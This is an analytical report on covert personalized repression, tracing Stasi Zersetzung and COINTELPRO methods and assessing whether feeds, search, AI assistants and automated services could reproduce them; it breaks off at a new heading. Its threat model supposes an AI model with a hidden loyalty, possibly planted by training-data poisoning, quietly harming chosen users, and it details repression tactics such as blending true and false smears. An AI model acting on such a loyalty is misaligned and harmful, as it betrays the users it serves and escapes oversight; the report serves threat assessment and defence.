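# Covert Personalized Repression Through AI Systems: Assessing the Threat, Its Detection and the Safeguards

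## What covert personalized repression is and what a threat assessment must establish

Covert personalized repression is harm inflicted on a chosen person to stop their political or social activity. The attacker tailors the harm to the victim's life and disguises it as bad luck, error or routine, so that nobody can show who is responsible. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, made it a formal procedure called *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"). According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the online archive of Stasi records, the Stasi used it instead of prosecution when an arrest seemed politically unwise.

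The Stasi relied on officers, informers and cooperative institutions. Many of the small decisions that such people could once influence now pass through the feeds, search results, AI assistants and automated services that people use to learn, communicate and get things done. Together these make up the AI-mediated information environment. A threat assessment has to establish whether those who control this environment could use it to repress people as the Stasi did, how many people they could target, and how anyone would notice.

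Covert personalized repression has four defining features. First, the attacker has chosen this person, by name or by account, and not just a group to which the person belongs. Second, the attacker tailors the harm to the target, using knowledge of a job, a marriage, a debt or an ambition. Third, the attacker stays hidden, which requires deniability, meaning that chance, error or routine would also explain the act. Fourth, the purpose is to stop the person's political or social activity without arrest or trial. Purpose is usually the hardest to prove, but a stalker or a business rival may also choose a victim, tailor the harm and hide, so only purpose distinguishes repression from private malice.

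### One journalist, several kinds of pressure

Suppose a journalist named Selma has fled her country and runs a small investigative site from abroad. Her old government collects the phone records of everyone at home, which include some of her calls. This is mass surveillance, which doesn't single her out and hasn't yet changed anything in her life. The government also blocks her site, which is censorship. It targets the text and affects every reader in the country alike. A television series about treacherous exiles is propaganda aimed at the public. If a stranger phones Selma and mentions the street where her mother lives, that is open intimidation, which works only if she understands who is behind the call.

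Now suppose instead that a funder's reply lands in her spam folder, an old and false charge of plagiarism climbs to the top of the search results for her name, and her bank locks her account for an identity check in the week she is due to publish. Each event has a possible innocent explanation, and plenty of people with no enemies have experienced all three. If one office arranged them to make her stop publishing, she is a victim of covert personalized repression, but from what she can see, she can't tell this apart from bad luck.

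Real campaigns mix these types. ECNL (2026), a European centre for non-profit law, uses the term "digital transnational repression" for the use of digital tools by states and their proxies to silence people across borders, including exiled journalists. The tactics it lists include surveillance, spyware, online harassment and disinformation. Some of these prepare for covert harm, and some are harassment that the victim is meant to recognise. Covert personalized repression can also happen within one country, so neither category contains the other.

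Fabricated prosecutions are another borderline case of covert repression. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) lists offences with which recent dictators charged their opponents, including disrupting traffic, stealing street art and illegal elk hunting. In these cases the state hides its motive but brings the charges openly. Job loss and the denial of housing, education or travel documents come closer to covert repression because, as the article notes, a government can more easily present them as non-political. They qualify fully when the authority that wants the result also conceals its role in it.

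### Why a ruler might prefer the covert way

Some rulers prefer covert repression even though arrest is quicker and surer. The most developed explanation is in *Fear and Spin*, the opening chapter of Guriev and Treisman's book *Spin Dictators*, which contrasts two kinds of dictator. Dictators of fear kill and imprison people, and publicise it to deter others. Spin dictators hold elections, tolerate a few critical media outlets and survive by being popular. Visible violence is a failure for them because it damages their government's image as competent and responsive. Guriev and Treisman therefore say their most important rule is to avoid violent repression, or at least to camouflage it.

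They classify a leader as a spin dictator only if he or she averages fewer than ten political killings a year, never holds 1,000 or more political prisoners, and allows some opposition and criticism. Among dictators who lasted at least five years, they found that 60 percent of those who took office in the 1970s ruled by fear, compared with less than 10 percent of those who took office in the 2000s. The share ruling by spin rose from 13 to 53 percent between the two groups.

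Open violence also carries personal risks for the ruler. Guriev and Treisman cite a study of 46 crackdowns on unarmed protest between 1989 and 2011, each of which killed more than 25 people. In 30 percent of them the killing set off further mobilization, and in 17 percent members of the security forces defected. Most crackdowns did not backfire in these ways, but the risks give rulers a reason to prefer a quieter option if one exists. Leaders who had held political prisoners faced a 46 percent chance of exile, prison or death within a year of leaving office, against 17 percent for those who had not. Guriev and Treisman do not claim that this link is causal. They list rising education, international ties, the human rights movement and new information technology among the things that have made visible repression less attractive to rulers.

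This is evidence of a motive for covert repression, but it is little evidence of how common such repression is, because the data count deaths and prisoners, not ruined reputations or lost jobs. Much of what spin dictators do is also gentler than Zersetzung, such as bribing media owners or leaving a critic alone because hardly anyone reads the critic's work.

*Fear and Spin* points out that hiding repression also weakens its power to deter. If Selma's colleagues believe she was merely unlucky, what happened to her won't deter them. Covert repression is therefore much better suited to stopping one particular person than to frightening thousands.

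Rulers can also change their methods. Guriev argued in Project Syndicate in 2023 that Vladimir Putin had given up spin for fear once the invasion of Ukraine went wrong, and that Venezuela had gone the same way under Nicolás Maduro. SCEEUS's *Political Persecution in Russia and on the Occupied Areas of Ukraine* counts at least 4,884 political prisoners at the end of December 2025, well past the threshold of 1,000 even allowing for the added territory. Treisman, in Re:Russia, likewise describes the Kremlin as significantly more repressive in recent years. An assessor should still consider whether such a government uses covert means. It cannot simply arrest people who live abroad, so it is fairly safe to infer that exiles may face covert repression even when critics at home face prison.

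Officials in democracies can also have a motive for covert repression. An official who lacks the legal power to jail a critic has, if anything, more reason to look for a deniable method. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems used for surveillance, policing or military targeting in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It found features that enable authoritarian practices, such as weak oversight and the reuse of administrative data for punishment, in both democracies and autocracies.

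### What the software settles about a person

A social media feed has far more posts available than anyone could read, so software scores each one, typically by how likely the user is to respond to it, and puts the highest-scoring posts on top. This is called ranking, and it determines both what Selma sees and who sees her posts. Search engines rank web pages in a similar way. Reach restriction is when a platform shows an account's posts to fewer people, and it is called a shadow ban if the platform does not tell the account holder.

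An AI assistant writes a new answer each time. The answer depends on the model, the conversation, whatever the service has stored about the user, and system instructions, which come from the provider or deployer and which the user usually does not see. Assistants increasingly also take actions, such as sending messages or filling in forms. In the background, other automated services check identities, screen job applications, flag suspicious payments and set prices, and they often return only a yes, a no or an instruction to wait.

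These systems are useful because they treat people differently, as when a feed shows each user different posts, but this leaves users with no normal result to compare with their own. In the test behind Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), 437 shoppers in four cities added the same groceries to their Instacart carts at the same moment, and different shoppers saw different prices for 74 percent of the items. Instacart then ended the program, which it had presented as a way for retailers to learn what customers would pay, according to Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Nothing in the test suggests hostility towards any particular shopper. But it took hundreds of coordinated people to find differences that no single customer could have seen, and Selma, who has only one account, is in the same position as that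 single customer.

Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues call this isolation epistemic fragmentation in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*. Writing about advertising, they argue that teaching users to be alert does not solve the problem, since even a sophisticated person is vulnerable alone, and that platforms and regulators mostly lack the context to spot the harm from outside. The Oxford Internet Institute adds that targeting can also harm by omission, as when shoe advertisements crowd out job advertisements. Omission matters a good deal for covert repression because Selma can show the police a threatening message but not an invitation that never reached her. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* also argues that profiling can leave people unable to make sense of important parts of their own experience, whether or not they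 can prove anything.

Researchers saw the political danger early. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) predicted that AI would make attacks "finely targeted, difficult to attribute" and warned that platforms could steer users towards or away from content. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) warned that personalised, human-like assistants would leave people open to inappropriate influence.

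### Five control positions

A threat model is a structured account of who might attack whom, by what means and with what resources, and how someone would notice or stop the attack. For this threat, it is most useful to sort attackers by control position, the place from which an attacker can alter what a system does to one person. The model itself is one such position. A model has a hidden loyalty if its training has given it a tendency to serve a particular party's interests while it appears to work normally.

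| Control position | Can touch | Cannot touch |
|---|---|---|
| The system's owner | Ranking, system instructions, training, account status and internal logs, for any user | Other companies' systems; copies and records that users or staff keep elsewhere |
| A state that owns or compels it | What the owner can touch, possibly across several services, combined with official records | Services outside its legal and commercial reach |
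| An insider | The accounts, data and settings that the job gives access to | Changes that need a colleague's approval; logs in other hands |
| An outsider who games the rules | Whatever the system reacts to: complaints, fake accounts, planted web pages | Internal settings and private data |
| A model with a hidden loyalty or aims of its own | Its own answers, and actions through the tools it has | Anything beyond those tools; people it has no way to recognise |

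Owners have already used their position to influence users on a large scale. Brundage and colleagues cite the Facebook experiment that became public in 2014, in which the company altered the feeds of over half a million users and modestly changed the emotional tone of their posts. Doing the same to a single account would require the same kind of access, though the experiment is not evidence that Facebook ever did so.

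The documented cases of state pressure on AI companies concern what a model tells everyone. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment techniques, cites Chinese laws on AI output and the Trump administration's push for American companies to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion. These cases do not establish whether any government has asked a company to give a particular user worse answers.

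Jurisdiction limits the state more than the table suggests. Selma's old government cannot order a foreign platform to bury her posts, so it has to act from a weaker position. It can try to recruit someone who works there or flood the platform with complaints about her. The weaker positions do have an advantage for the state, because the company can deny everything in good faith. After a wave of false complaints, the moderators who suspend Selma's account may believe they are enforcing a policy.

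A disloyal model is even harder to trace, because nobody has to give an order at the time of the harm. Someone could conceivably create one by tampering with training data, which Brundage and colleagues listed in 2018 among the ways to plant backdoors in consumer models. If the model pursues its own aims, there is no human principal to find, and safeguards that monitor only employees and officials would miss it.

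### The questions, and how firmly anyone can answer them

The questions of the assessment build on one another, so their order matters:

1. Method: how did covert personalized repression work when people did it by hand, and what did it require?
2. Actors: which governments and agencies already use AI against critics, and for what?
3. Means: which of the old effects could feeds, search, assistants and online services reproduce, and from which control position?
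4. Scale: how many people could an attacker handle at once?
5. Detection: how could a victim, a platform or an auditor tell targeting from ordinary misfortune?
6. Safeguards: which measures would stop or expose an attacker in each position?

A threat assessment starts with the method of repression because an assessor who starts with the technical means tends to list everything software could do to a person. Knowing the method narrows that list to effects that secret police have actually wanted. Scale comes before detection because it affects the base rate, which is how common targeting is in a group before anyone looks at a particular person. The same run of bad luck is less likely to be the result of targeting if an attacker can target fifty people than if it can target fifty thousand.

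Automation may make it easy to harass a person but do little to help a ruler pick the right target. Brundage and colleagues described a trade-off between reaching many victims and tailoring an attack to each, and expected AI to weaken it. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, false predictions still constrain AI-enabled repression, and systems trained on data from a frightened population learn from evasive and censored signals.

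The evidence for these answers will vary in strength, so an assessment should label each claim with one of three levels of support. A claim is *documented* if files, court findings, measurements or other reliable records show that what it describes has happened in the world, as with the Instacart prices. It is *shown possible in an experiment* if researchers have produced the effect under test conditions. Brundage and colleagues describe an early example, a fully automated system from the security company ZeroFox that wrote tweets tailored to a user's interests and got many people to click on a link that could have been malicious. A claim is *inferred* if it follows from known motives and capabilities but nobody has yet observed or demonstrated it.

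Each label applies to a single claim, not to related claims. It is documented that governments pursue exiled journalists, and it has been shown that software can tailor a message to a stranger. The claim that Selma's government is targeting her this way through her assistant would remain an inference until someone produced evidence about her case.

Secrecy makes this discipline hard to apply. Sania and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their study because they had to rely on public information about covert systems, and a successful covert operation would leave even less to find. The absence of a record is therefore only weak evidence that nothing happened, but it does not support a claim that something did. Such a claim remains an inference unless other evidence supports it.

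## Describing the method from the secret police's own files

Zersetzung is probably the best-documented form of covert personalized repression, because the Stasi put its methods in writing and the state that guarded the files then collapsed. The central text is Directive 1/76, which Erich Mielke, the minister for state security, issued in January 1976. It set the rules for the "operational case" (*Operativer Vorgang*), the Stasi's formal secret investigation of a person or group, and includes a chapter on Zersetzung. The directive records only what the leadership wanted, so to learn what officers did, historians depend on the case files and on victims who later compared those files with their own memories.

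### Why the Stasi turned to it in the 1970s

For its first two decades the Stasi mostly arrested the people it regarded as enemies. East Germany's leadership then sought to persecute its opponents less visibly. LAkD's *Zersetzung* (2024), a summary by the Brandenburg state commissioner for the legacy of the communist dictatorship, attributes this change to foreign policy. After a treaty with West Germany in 1972, East Germany opened diplomatic relations with many countries and joined the United Nations. In 1975 it signed the Helsinki Final Act, which committed it to respect human rights. Embassies and foreign press offices opened in East Berlin, so foreigners whose opinion the leadership cared about could now witness arrests.

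Guriev and Treisman attribute this motive to their spin dictators, although East Germany also went on imprisoning opponents. According to the Bundesarchiv's *Begleittexte zum Foliensatz* (2026), teaching texts from the federal archive that holds the Stasi's records, officers were already spreading rumours and half-truths in the 1950s, at first mainly against opponents abroad. In the 1970s the Stasi turned these methods increasingly on people at home, and in 1976 it formally defined them. The archive adds that the Stasi also used Zersetzung where it expected that prison would not deter opponents, a motive unrelated to foreign opinion.

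The directive names other uses for Zersetzung besides replacing a politically unwelcome trial. Some were preventive, and Zersetzung could also accompany a prosecution, for instance to break up the rest of a group. *Zersetzung als moderne Repressionsmaßnahme* (Nussmann and Guski-Leinwand, 2023), a review of the research, adds that the Stasi used it against people whose conduct did not justify arrest even under East German law. A target therefore need not have done anything illegal, and an arrest does not rule out covert measures before or after it.

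### From a first lead to an approved plan

A case usually began with a hint that someone had committed an offence, which in practice mostly meant a breach of the state's political norms. A lighter check on the person often came first. Some leads came from ordinary administration. Under the directive, as transcribed by the Stasi-Mediathek, officers were to influence how the police looked for signs of hostile activity when the police investigated common crimes or processed applications to emigrate or to marry someone from a non-socialist country.

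Once the case was open, officers gathered information about the target and the target's family, friends and colleagues. According to the Bundesarchiv, the Stasi listened to almost 2.6 million telephone calls in 1986 and wrote about 170,000 reports on them. Its postal inspectors checked some 90,000 items a day, and the staff who read copied letters each read up to 800 a day. Bugging a room took so much preparation that the Stasi did it only about a sixth as often as it tapped telephones. Officers also searched homes comparatively rarely, because a secret search required them to keep every tenant and neighbour away until they had finished.

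Officers then analysed the information they had. The directive made this analysis the precondition for effective measures and required them to look for "points of attachment" (*Anknüpfungspunkte*), such as existing conflicts, disagreements or compromising material. They charted a target's relationships, profiled his or her personality, and noted things like a divorce, a drinking problem, a failure at work or homosexuality. It was generally easier to worsen an existing problem than to create a new one, and a quarrel with a history also looked more natural to everyone involved.

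Officers then set a goal. The directive's general aims were to fragment, paralyse, disorganise and isolate "hostile-negative forces", but officers could also try to get a particular person to give up his or her views. They had to work out a detailed plan and have a senior officer approve it. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the head of a main department, an independent department or a district administration approved plans against ordinary targets. The minister or the responsible deputy approved plans against organisations, groups and prominent people. These approvals are one reason so much evidence exists. An organisation that wants to control its own secret operations has to keep records, and investigators can look for similar records elsewhere.

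### The forms in the directive

The directive lists seven forms that the Stasi considered proven. The examples in the table come from the Bundesarchiv.

| Form in Directive 1/76 | How it could look in practice |
|---|---|
| Discrediting a person's reputation with a mixture of true and false claims | Rumours of adultery, mental illness or work for the Stasi; forged letters and photographs |
| Organising failures at work and in social life | A university refuses to admit a student to an exam, citing poor results |
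| Undermining convictions and creating doubt about one's prospects | A demotion or distant transfer, with a hint that the person's own performance is to blame |
| Creating mistrust and mutual suspicion in a group | Police arrest several members, release one within minutes and tell the others that this one cooperated |
| Creating or sharpening rivalries by exploiting members' weaknesses | An informer challenges the person who has been leading the group |
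| Keeping a group busy with its internal problems | An informer stirs up resentment about who does the work |
| Restricting contact between members by legal means | Conscription, a job in another town, or sudden approval of one member's application to emigrate |

For the first form, the directive called for combining true, checkable and damaging facts with false claims that were credible and that nobody could refute. A target who denies the whole story can be proved wrong about the true part, but admitting that part makes the rest more believable. Suppose Selma, the exiled journalist, really did leave a newspaper after a quarrel with her editor. A rumour that she left because she had invented her sources would be very hard to answer, since she could only disprove it by naming them.

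Several of the other forms are decisions that institutions make every day for good reasons. Some even look like good fortune. For example, unexpected career opportunities appear in the archive as a way to loosen the ties within a group, so an assessor who looks only for harm could miss part of a campaign.

The directive also lists techniques, including anonymous letters and calls, photographs of real or staged meetings, rumours, deliberate leaks and summonses to government offices. It told officers to apply these "creatively" and develop them further. Its general rules for coordinated schemes, also transcribed by the Stasi-Mediathek, warned against formulaic and repeated use. Officers who followed these instructions would have left no standard pattern. A checklist of known tricks is therefore a weak way to detect such operations, though it can still show which parts of a person's life an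 attacker might target.

### Who carried it out

Officers planned the measures, but the directive called for reliable and proven informers to carry them out. An informer was already part of the target's life, as a colleague, a friend or a member of the same reading group, and could start a rumour or contradict a speaker without attracting attention. The Bundesarchiv also describes assignments that went much further, in which an informer was to begin an affair with a target's wife so that trouble at home would leave the target no energy for politics.

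Every state body, as well as the parties and mass organisations, had a duty to help the Stasi, which called this "political-operational cooperation". A personnel department had to open its files on request. A head teacher had to pass instructions on to teachers and pupils, and an official might summon a citizen to an appointment so that the Stasi could search the empty flat. According to the archive, many measures would have been impossible without such help. The Stasi did not have to tell a clerk or teacher at the end of the chain what an instruction was for, and people in that position could later say truthfully that they had only followed procedure.

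The last step was to record the results. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the directive required truthful and detailed reports on what informers had done and achieved. For coordinated schemes, it also required officers to find the causes of failures and keep the effort proportionate to the expected benefit. The Stasi taught all this to its staff. Its law college in Potsdam had a chair in what it called operational psychology, and officers wrote theses there on Zersetzung. The Stasi-Mediathek describes one by a captain on how to use it against artists and writers.

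### A pastor, a dissident and some angry visitors

LAkD describes two operations in which the Stasi combined these methods. In one, code-named "Virus", the Stasi drew up a Zersetzung plan in 1983 against a peace circle in the Berlin district of Pankow. The circle met in the local church and needed the parish's consent to work, so officers chose to discredit a pastor who was active in the circle. They circulated photomontages in the parish and the peace circle that portrayed her partner as a deceived husband. The rumour of an affair unsettled the parish, and after four weeks the pastor reported the matter to the police without naming a suspect.

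The Stasi used her complaint to spread the rumour further. On its instructions, the police summoned her friends, relatives and strangers for questioning about it. Each interview spread the rumour to someone new and made it seem more credible. When the pastor tried to withdraw the complaint, the police refused, and they closed the investigation without result only months later. Meanwhile, Stasi staff attended the circle's public events in large numbers and steered the discussion. They did this more to make the evenings unattractive to people looking for open debate than to win the argument.

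The pastor's complaint failed her because the attacker controlled the office that received it. Any complaint procedure today, including a platform's appeals desk, could fail in the same way. A safeguard that depends on the victim's report works only if the report goes to someone the attacker cannot instruct and the inquiry does not repeat the damage.

The operation against the dissident Wolfgang Templin went differently. Strangers began to turn up at his door to buy or sell something, saying he had answered their small ads with the best offer. Templin had made no offers. Such ads were important in an economy of shortages, and many of the visitors were furious at being deceived. He asked them for the cards he had supposedly written, and as his collection grew it became easier to calm new visitors, who could see that something was wrong. After some weeks he received notice of freight deliveries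 of live chicks, and detectives called to investigate the scale of his trading. Templin then went public. The West German magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a report, and the Stasi broke off the operation.

Templin had two advantages that most victims lack. His visitors were independent witnesses carrying physical evidence that he could collect and compare, and he had access to a magazine that the Stasi did not control. This is only one case, and the Stasi might have stopped for other reasons, but the sequence of events suggests that exposure could make an operation not worth continuing.

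His case also shows that deniability comes in degrees. The Bundesarchiv distinguishes measures in which the Stasi stayed invisible from a "strategy of unsettling", in which victims could recognise who was behind the trouble. It includes weeks of noticeable shadowing, harassment by telephone and deliveries of unordered goods in this strategy. These victims had no other explanation for what was happening to them, yet it was almost impossible for them to prove that the events were coordinated, let alone that the Stasi was responsible. An attacker can therefore be safe even when the victim is almost certain of the truth, as long as nobody else has reason to believe it.

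At the other extreme, the victim does not suspect that anyone has done anything. In November 1976 the Stasi arrested several members of a dissident circle in Jena but deliberately did not arrest another, Siegfried Reiprich. Interrogators told the prisoners, or hinted, that he had testified against them. The state later expelled the prisoners to the West without trial, and some of them publicly discussed their suspicion of Reiprich there. According to LAkD, the rumour did not fully disappear until the files opened. Because the Stasi harmed Reiprich by not arresting him, he had little to complain about.

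### How many officers and how many victims

The Stasi employed about 2,700 people in 1950 and 91,015 at its peak in 1989. Roughly 10,000 of the latter worked in foreign espionage. The Bundesarchiv cites estimates that about a third of all staff in the 1980s worked in administration, technical support, medical care and other non-operational jobs.

Informer counts are less certain. The Bundesarchiv puts the number in 1989 at about 180,000 and the Stasi-Mediathek at about 189,000, or one for every 89 citizens. Complete yearly figures survive only for 1983 to 1985 and for 1988, so the figures for other years are extrapolations. Higher totals also circulate, partly because some count everyone who informed at any time between 1950 and 1989, about 620,000 people. Most informers mainly watched and reported. In December 1988, only about 3,900 belonged to the category that worked directly on suspected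 enemies, and that number is a better guide to the Stasi's capacity for close personal operations than the total number of informers.

The historian Mike Dennis estimates that there were 4,500 to 5,000 operational cases a year between 1985 and 1988. This is not a count of Zersetzung victims, because one case could cover a whole group, and a case could end in prosecution, in recruitment of the suspect as an informer or in nothing. The usual figure for Zersetzung is about 5,000 people with lasting harm, which LAkD traces to a 2007 estimate by Saxony's commissioner for the Stasi files. The two numbers are similar only by chance, since the first counts cases in a single year and the second counts people over the whole period. The International Rehabilitation Council for Torture Victims gives a much larger figure of 300,000 to 500,000 victims, but that figure also covers physical torture and other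 gross human rights violations, so it should not be quoted for Zersetzung alone.

The Bundesarchiv concludes that the Stasi used Zersetzung relatively rarely, because it usually took a lot of staff and time and its success was hard to predict. The Stasi assigned about three officers to each individual target and four or five to each group. If it had handled 5,000 individual cases a year in this way, and each officer had worked on only one, it would have needed 15,000 officers, or about a quarter of its operational staff. Even with an informer for every 89 citizens, labour limited the number of victims, and automation might loosen that limit.

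### What it did to people and to places

The longest of the well-described cases is that of a man the literature calls Herr P. He had criticised the publishing house where he worked, left the trade union federation, stayed away from an election and applied to emigrate. Nussmann and Guski-Leinwand, retelling a case Pross first described in 2002, report that his superiors belittled and defamed him for more than ten years. They cut his pay, and he eventually lost the right to work at all. The Stasi also "worked on" his son. The family fell apart, and the son killed himself. Herr P. did not know at the time that these were targeted attacks, and he learned many of the details only from his file.

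Spitzer and colleagues, whose studies Nussmann and Guski-Leinwand summarise, clinically examined victims of Zersetzung and found that 60 to 70 percent had a mental disorder. Depression and other mood disorders were the most common, affecting 34 to 38 percent of victims at some time in their lives, followed by somatoform disorders (physical complaints without a sufficient physical explanation) at 28 percent and anxiety disorders at 23 to 26 percent. The victims also reported worse health, a lower quality of life and more difficulty dealing with other people than the general population.

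These figures fit the mechanism the review proposes. Prolonged stress is more damaging when it is unpredictable and has no visible source, and Zersetzung also took away the money, work and friendships that help people cope. But the studies looked at victims years afterwards and could not compare them with otherwise identical people the Stasi had left alone. Mental disorders are also common in any population over a lifetime, so the 60 to 70 percent figure does not measure the extra harm Zersetzung caused. It is believable that Zersetzung damaged its victims' mental health, but the exact size of the effect is unknown.

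One measure undermined the victim's trust in her own perception. The Bundesarchiv reports that officers repeatedly moved objects in a young woman's flat until she withdrew from her normal life and sought medical treatment for what she took to be a nervous breakdown.

The wider social costs are easier to study because the density of informers varied from place to place. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), the economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared counties on either side of East German district borders, where neighbouring areas could have quite different numbers of informers because the Stasi's district offices ran their networks differently. After reunification, people in counties with more informers trusted each other and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, were more exposed to unemployment and were less often self-employed.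 The border comparison is fairly persuasive evidence that surveillance caused these differences, but it covers surveillance as a whole and cannot isolate the effect of Zersetzung.

### How far anyone can show that it worked

Most of the evidence on whether Zersetzung succeeded comes from the people who carried it out. The directive required honest reporting, but it also made results the decisive test of a coordinated scheme. This gave officers a reason to describe a quarrel in a peace group as their own achievement, even if the members would have fallen out anyway. When a file shows that the Stasi planned a measure and that the target later gave up politics, it usually cannot show that the first caused the second, because people also leave opposition groups when they have children, get tired or receive permission to emigrate.

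Pechmann (1986), a thesis from the Stasi's law college on operations against organisers of political opposition, describes Zersetzung as a long-term, complicated process that needs thorough preparation. Nussmann and Guski-Leinwand note that researchers doubt how scientific or useful the college's operational psychology was. They find no clear evidence in the wider literature that any form of repression reliably suppresses protest, and suspect that governments often react to opposition without checking whether their methods work.

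Some independent evidence suggests, more narrowly, that sustained pressure can wear people down. Peña, Meier and Nah studied 130 activists in Colombia, Indonesia and Kenya, and those at the highest risk reported changing their behaviour to avoid trouble, which made their lives and work harder still. However, the activists faced open as well as covert threats.

The harm to individuals and the intention to stop their political activity are both documented, but the method's political success is still largely inferred from the Stasi's own reports. The mass protests of 1989 do not settle the question, because Zersetzung may have silenced particular people for years even though it did not save the state. An assessor should judge harm and success separately, since a method can ruin someone's life without doing much for the government that uses it.

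### The FBI's version

Similar methods existed outside the communist bloc. From the 1950s to the early 1970s, the FBI ran secret programmes called COINTELPRO against the Black civil rights movement, left-wing groups and white supremacist organisations. It infiltrated groups, defamed members and destroyed personal relationships. Nussmann and Guski-Leinwand see this as a sign that Zersetzung was part of a broader development not limited to dictatorships.

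In the best-known case, the FBI sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter in November 1964, together with a recording from its bugs in his hotel rooms. Writing as a disappointed Black American, the FBI threatened to expose him and told him there was only one thing left for him to do, which King understood as a call to kill himself. A Stasi officer would have recognized the combination of private information from surveillance, a false sender and a threat fitted to one man's marriage and public standing.

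The FBI had no general power to order a university to fail a student or an employer to transfer a worker, so it relied more on letters, informers and tips to people who might act on them. In both countries the decisive proof came from the agency's own records, but those records came to light in different ways. In March 1971 activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed the files they found to newspapers. The FBI formally ended COINTELPRO within weeks, and a Senate committee under Frank Church later investigated it in detail. A free press and an independent legislature could act once they had the documents, but they had not discovered the programme themselves in some fifteen years.

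### After the files opened

In 1991 Germany passed a law that let victims of the Stasi apply to read their files. The Bundesarchiv notes that most of those who had suspected the Stasi were right but could not prove it until the files opened. One of them was the writer Jürgen Fuchs. The Stasi imprisoned him in 1976, East Germany expelled him to West Berlin the following year, and the Stasi continued to pursue him there. Fuchs gave Zersetzung the name "quiet terror", and his 1994 study of it helped make the method known.

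After Fuchs and two other dissidents imprisoned at the same time died of cancer, some people suspected that the Stasi had deliberately exposed them to X-rays. The federal authority for the Stasi records investigated and found no documents to support this. It did find isolated cases in which the Stasi had used radioactive material for other purposes, such as marking documents, and had unintentionally caused harm. A person can be right about being a target but wrong about a particular event, so investigators have to test each claim separately. This is harder because Stasi officers destroyed some of their files before the archives were secure.

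Criminal law offered little recourse against Zersetzung. Spreading a false rumour, rejecting an application or moving a chair is at most a minor offence, and the serious harm comes from the combination of such acts. Nussmann and Guski-Leinwand explain that Zersetzung is also hard to classify as torture, because the victims were not in custody and many did not know that anyone was attacking them. In 2013, Knauer proposed making Zersetzung a crime of its own. This would allow a court to judge the campaign as a whole, although prosecutors would still have to link its parts to one perpetrator.

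Compensation is modest. Since 2019 German law has offered victims of Zersetzung a one-off payment of 1,500 euros. A reform that took effect in July 2025 raised the monthly pension for former political prisoners to 400 euros, but people who never went to prison do not qualify for it. The reform helps them more when they claim support for damage to their health, because under certain conditions the authorities must now presume that the persecution caused the illness. Claimants must still show that the Stasi targeted them, and they usually need a surviving file to do so.

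## Establishing what security agencies already do with AI

No security agency that uses AI today has lost control of its files as the Stasi did. AI companies can see what people type into their products, and the threat reports they sometimes publish about users they ban are the nearest substitute for such files. The most detailed evidence is in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

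### China's "cyber special operations"

OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account that it linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user regularly asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", which were covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. These requests gave OpenAI access to internal progress reports on the campaigns.

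Over time the drafts mentioned more than 100 tactics, many of them similar to those the Stasi used. Operators stoked tensions within dissident communities, put pressure on targets' families and tried to damage targets' mental health. They claimed to have published personal information about more than 20 dissidents to put psychological pressure on them, and to have sent one critic terrorist images by private message. In a smear campaign against three dissidents, they took an existing accusation of sexual abuse against one and invented claims linking the other two to it.

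One operation tried to harass the dissident Jie Lijian by falsely announcing his death. According to the user, operators made a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone and posted them in bulk. Outside evidence supports this claim. In October 2023, the Chinese service of Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, reported that such material had spread that August. OpenAI also found an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that had posted an obituary at the time.

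The drafts repeatedly stressed the value of combining online and offline measures. The user described how police officers might make false accusations about a suspect to an employer or landlord, or put up posters about the suspect in their home town. The false accusations are the tactic closest to Zersetzung, because people lose jobs and flats for many reasons, and the employer or landlord who acts on an accusation may never learn where it came from. However, OpenAI reports the accusations as something officers might do and names no victim.

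Operators also impersonated another country's government. According to the user, they once posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. Anyone who believed the warning would have known about the threat but blamed the wrong state. Another time, operators forged US county court documents and presented them to a social media platform to try to get content removed. A Chinese official noted that the operators had not completed this attempt but that it showed potential.

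Much of this was only partly covert. Jie would have known from reading his own obituary that someone was targeting him, and he could probably guess who. This is closer to the Stasi's "strategy of unsettling" than to its invisible measures.

According to one draft, 300 operators in a single province worked on these campaigns, and other drafts mentioned similar teams elsewhere. But the measured results were weak. According to another draft, the user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or less than 0.3 percent, received more than 300 shares or comments. A campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, also drew little attention. OpenAI found YouTube videos with single-digit views, and the most popular meme it found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views.

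These figures are much more useful for judging propaganda than harassment, because a threatening message has to reach only one person. The drafts also claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, become less active or given up altogether. OpenAI could neither prove nor disprove this. When it checked the X accounts of three named targets at the end of November 2025, all three were still active, although X had restricted Hui Bo's.

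ChatGPT played a small part, editing reports, so OpenAI directly saw only the operation's paperwork. When the user asked for help planning the Takaichi campaign, ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The posts that OpenAI found online did not appear to come from its models. According to the drafts, operators relied on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The drafts mentioned two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and said the teams used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing content. People ran the accounts and put up the posters.

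Private contractors do some of this work too. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a group of banned users who probably worked at a Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, the exile behind the X account "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", but it refused to write personal attacks on him. A second group asked for the concept of a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send out risk notifications. The model gave general advice on storing and managing data but none on how to collect it.

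### Searching for leverage

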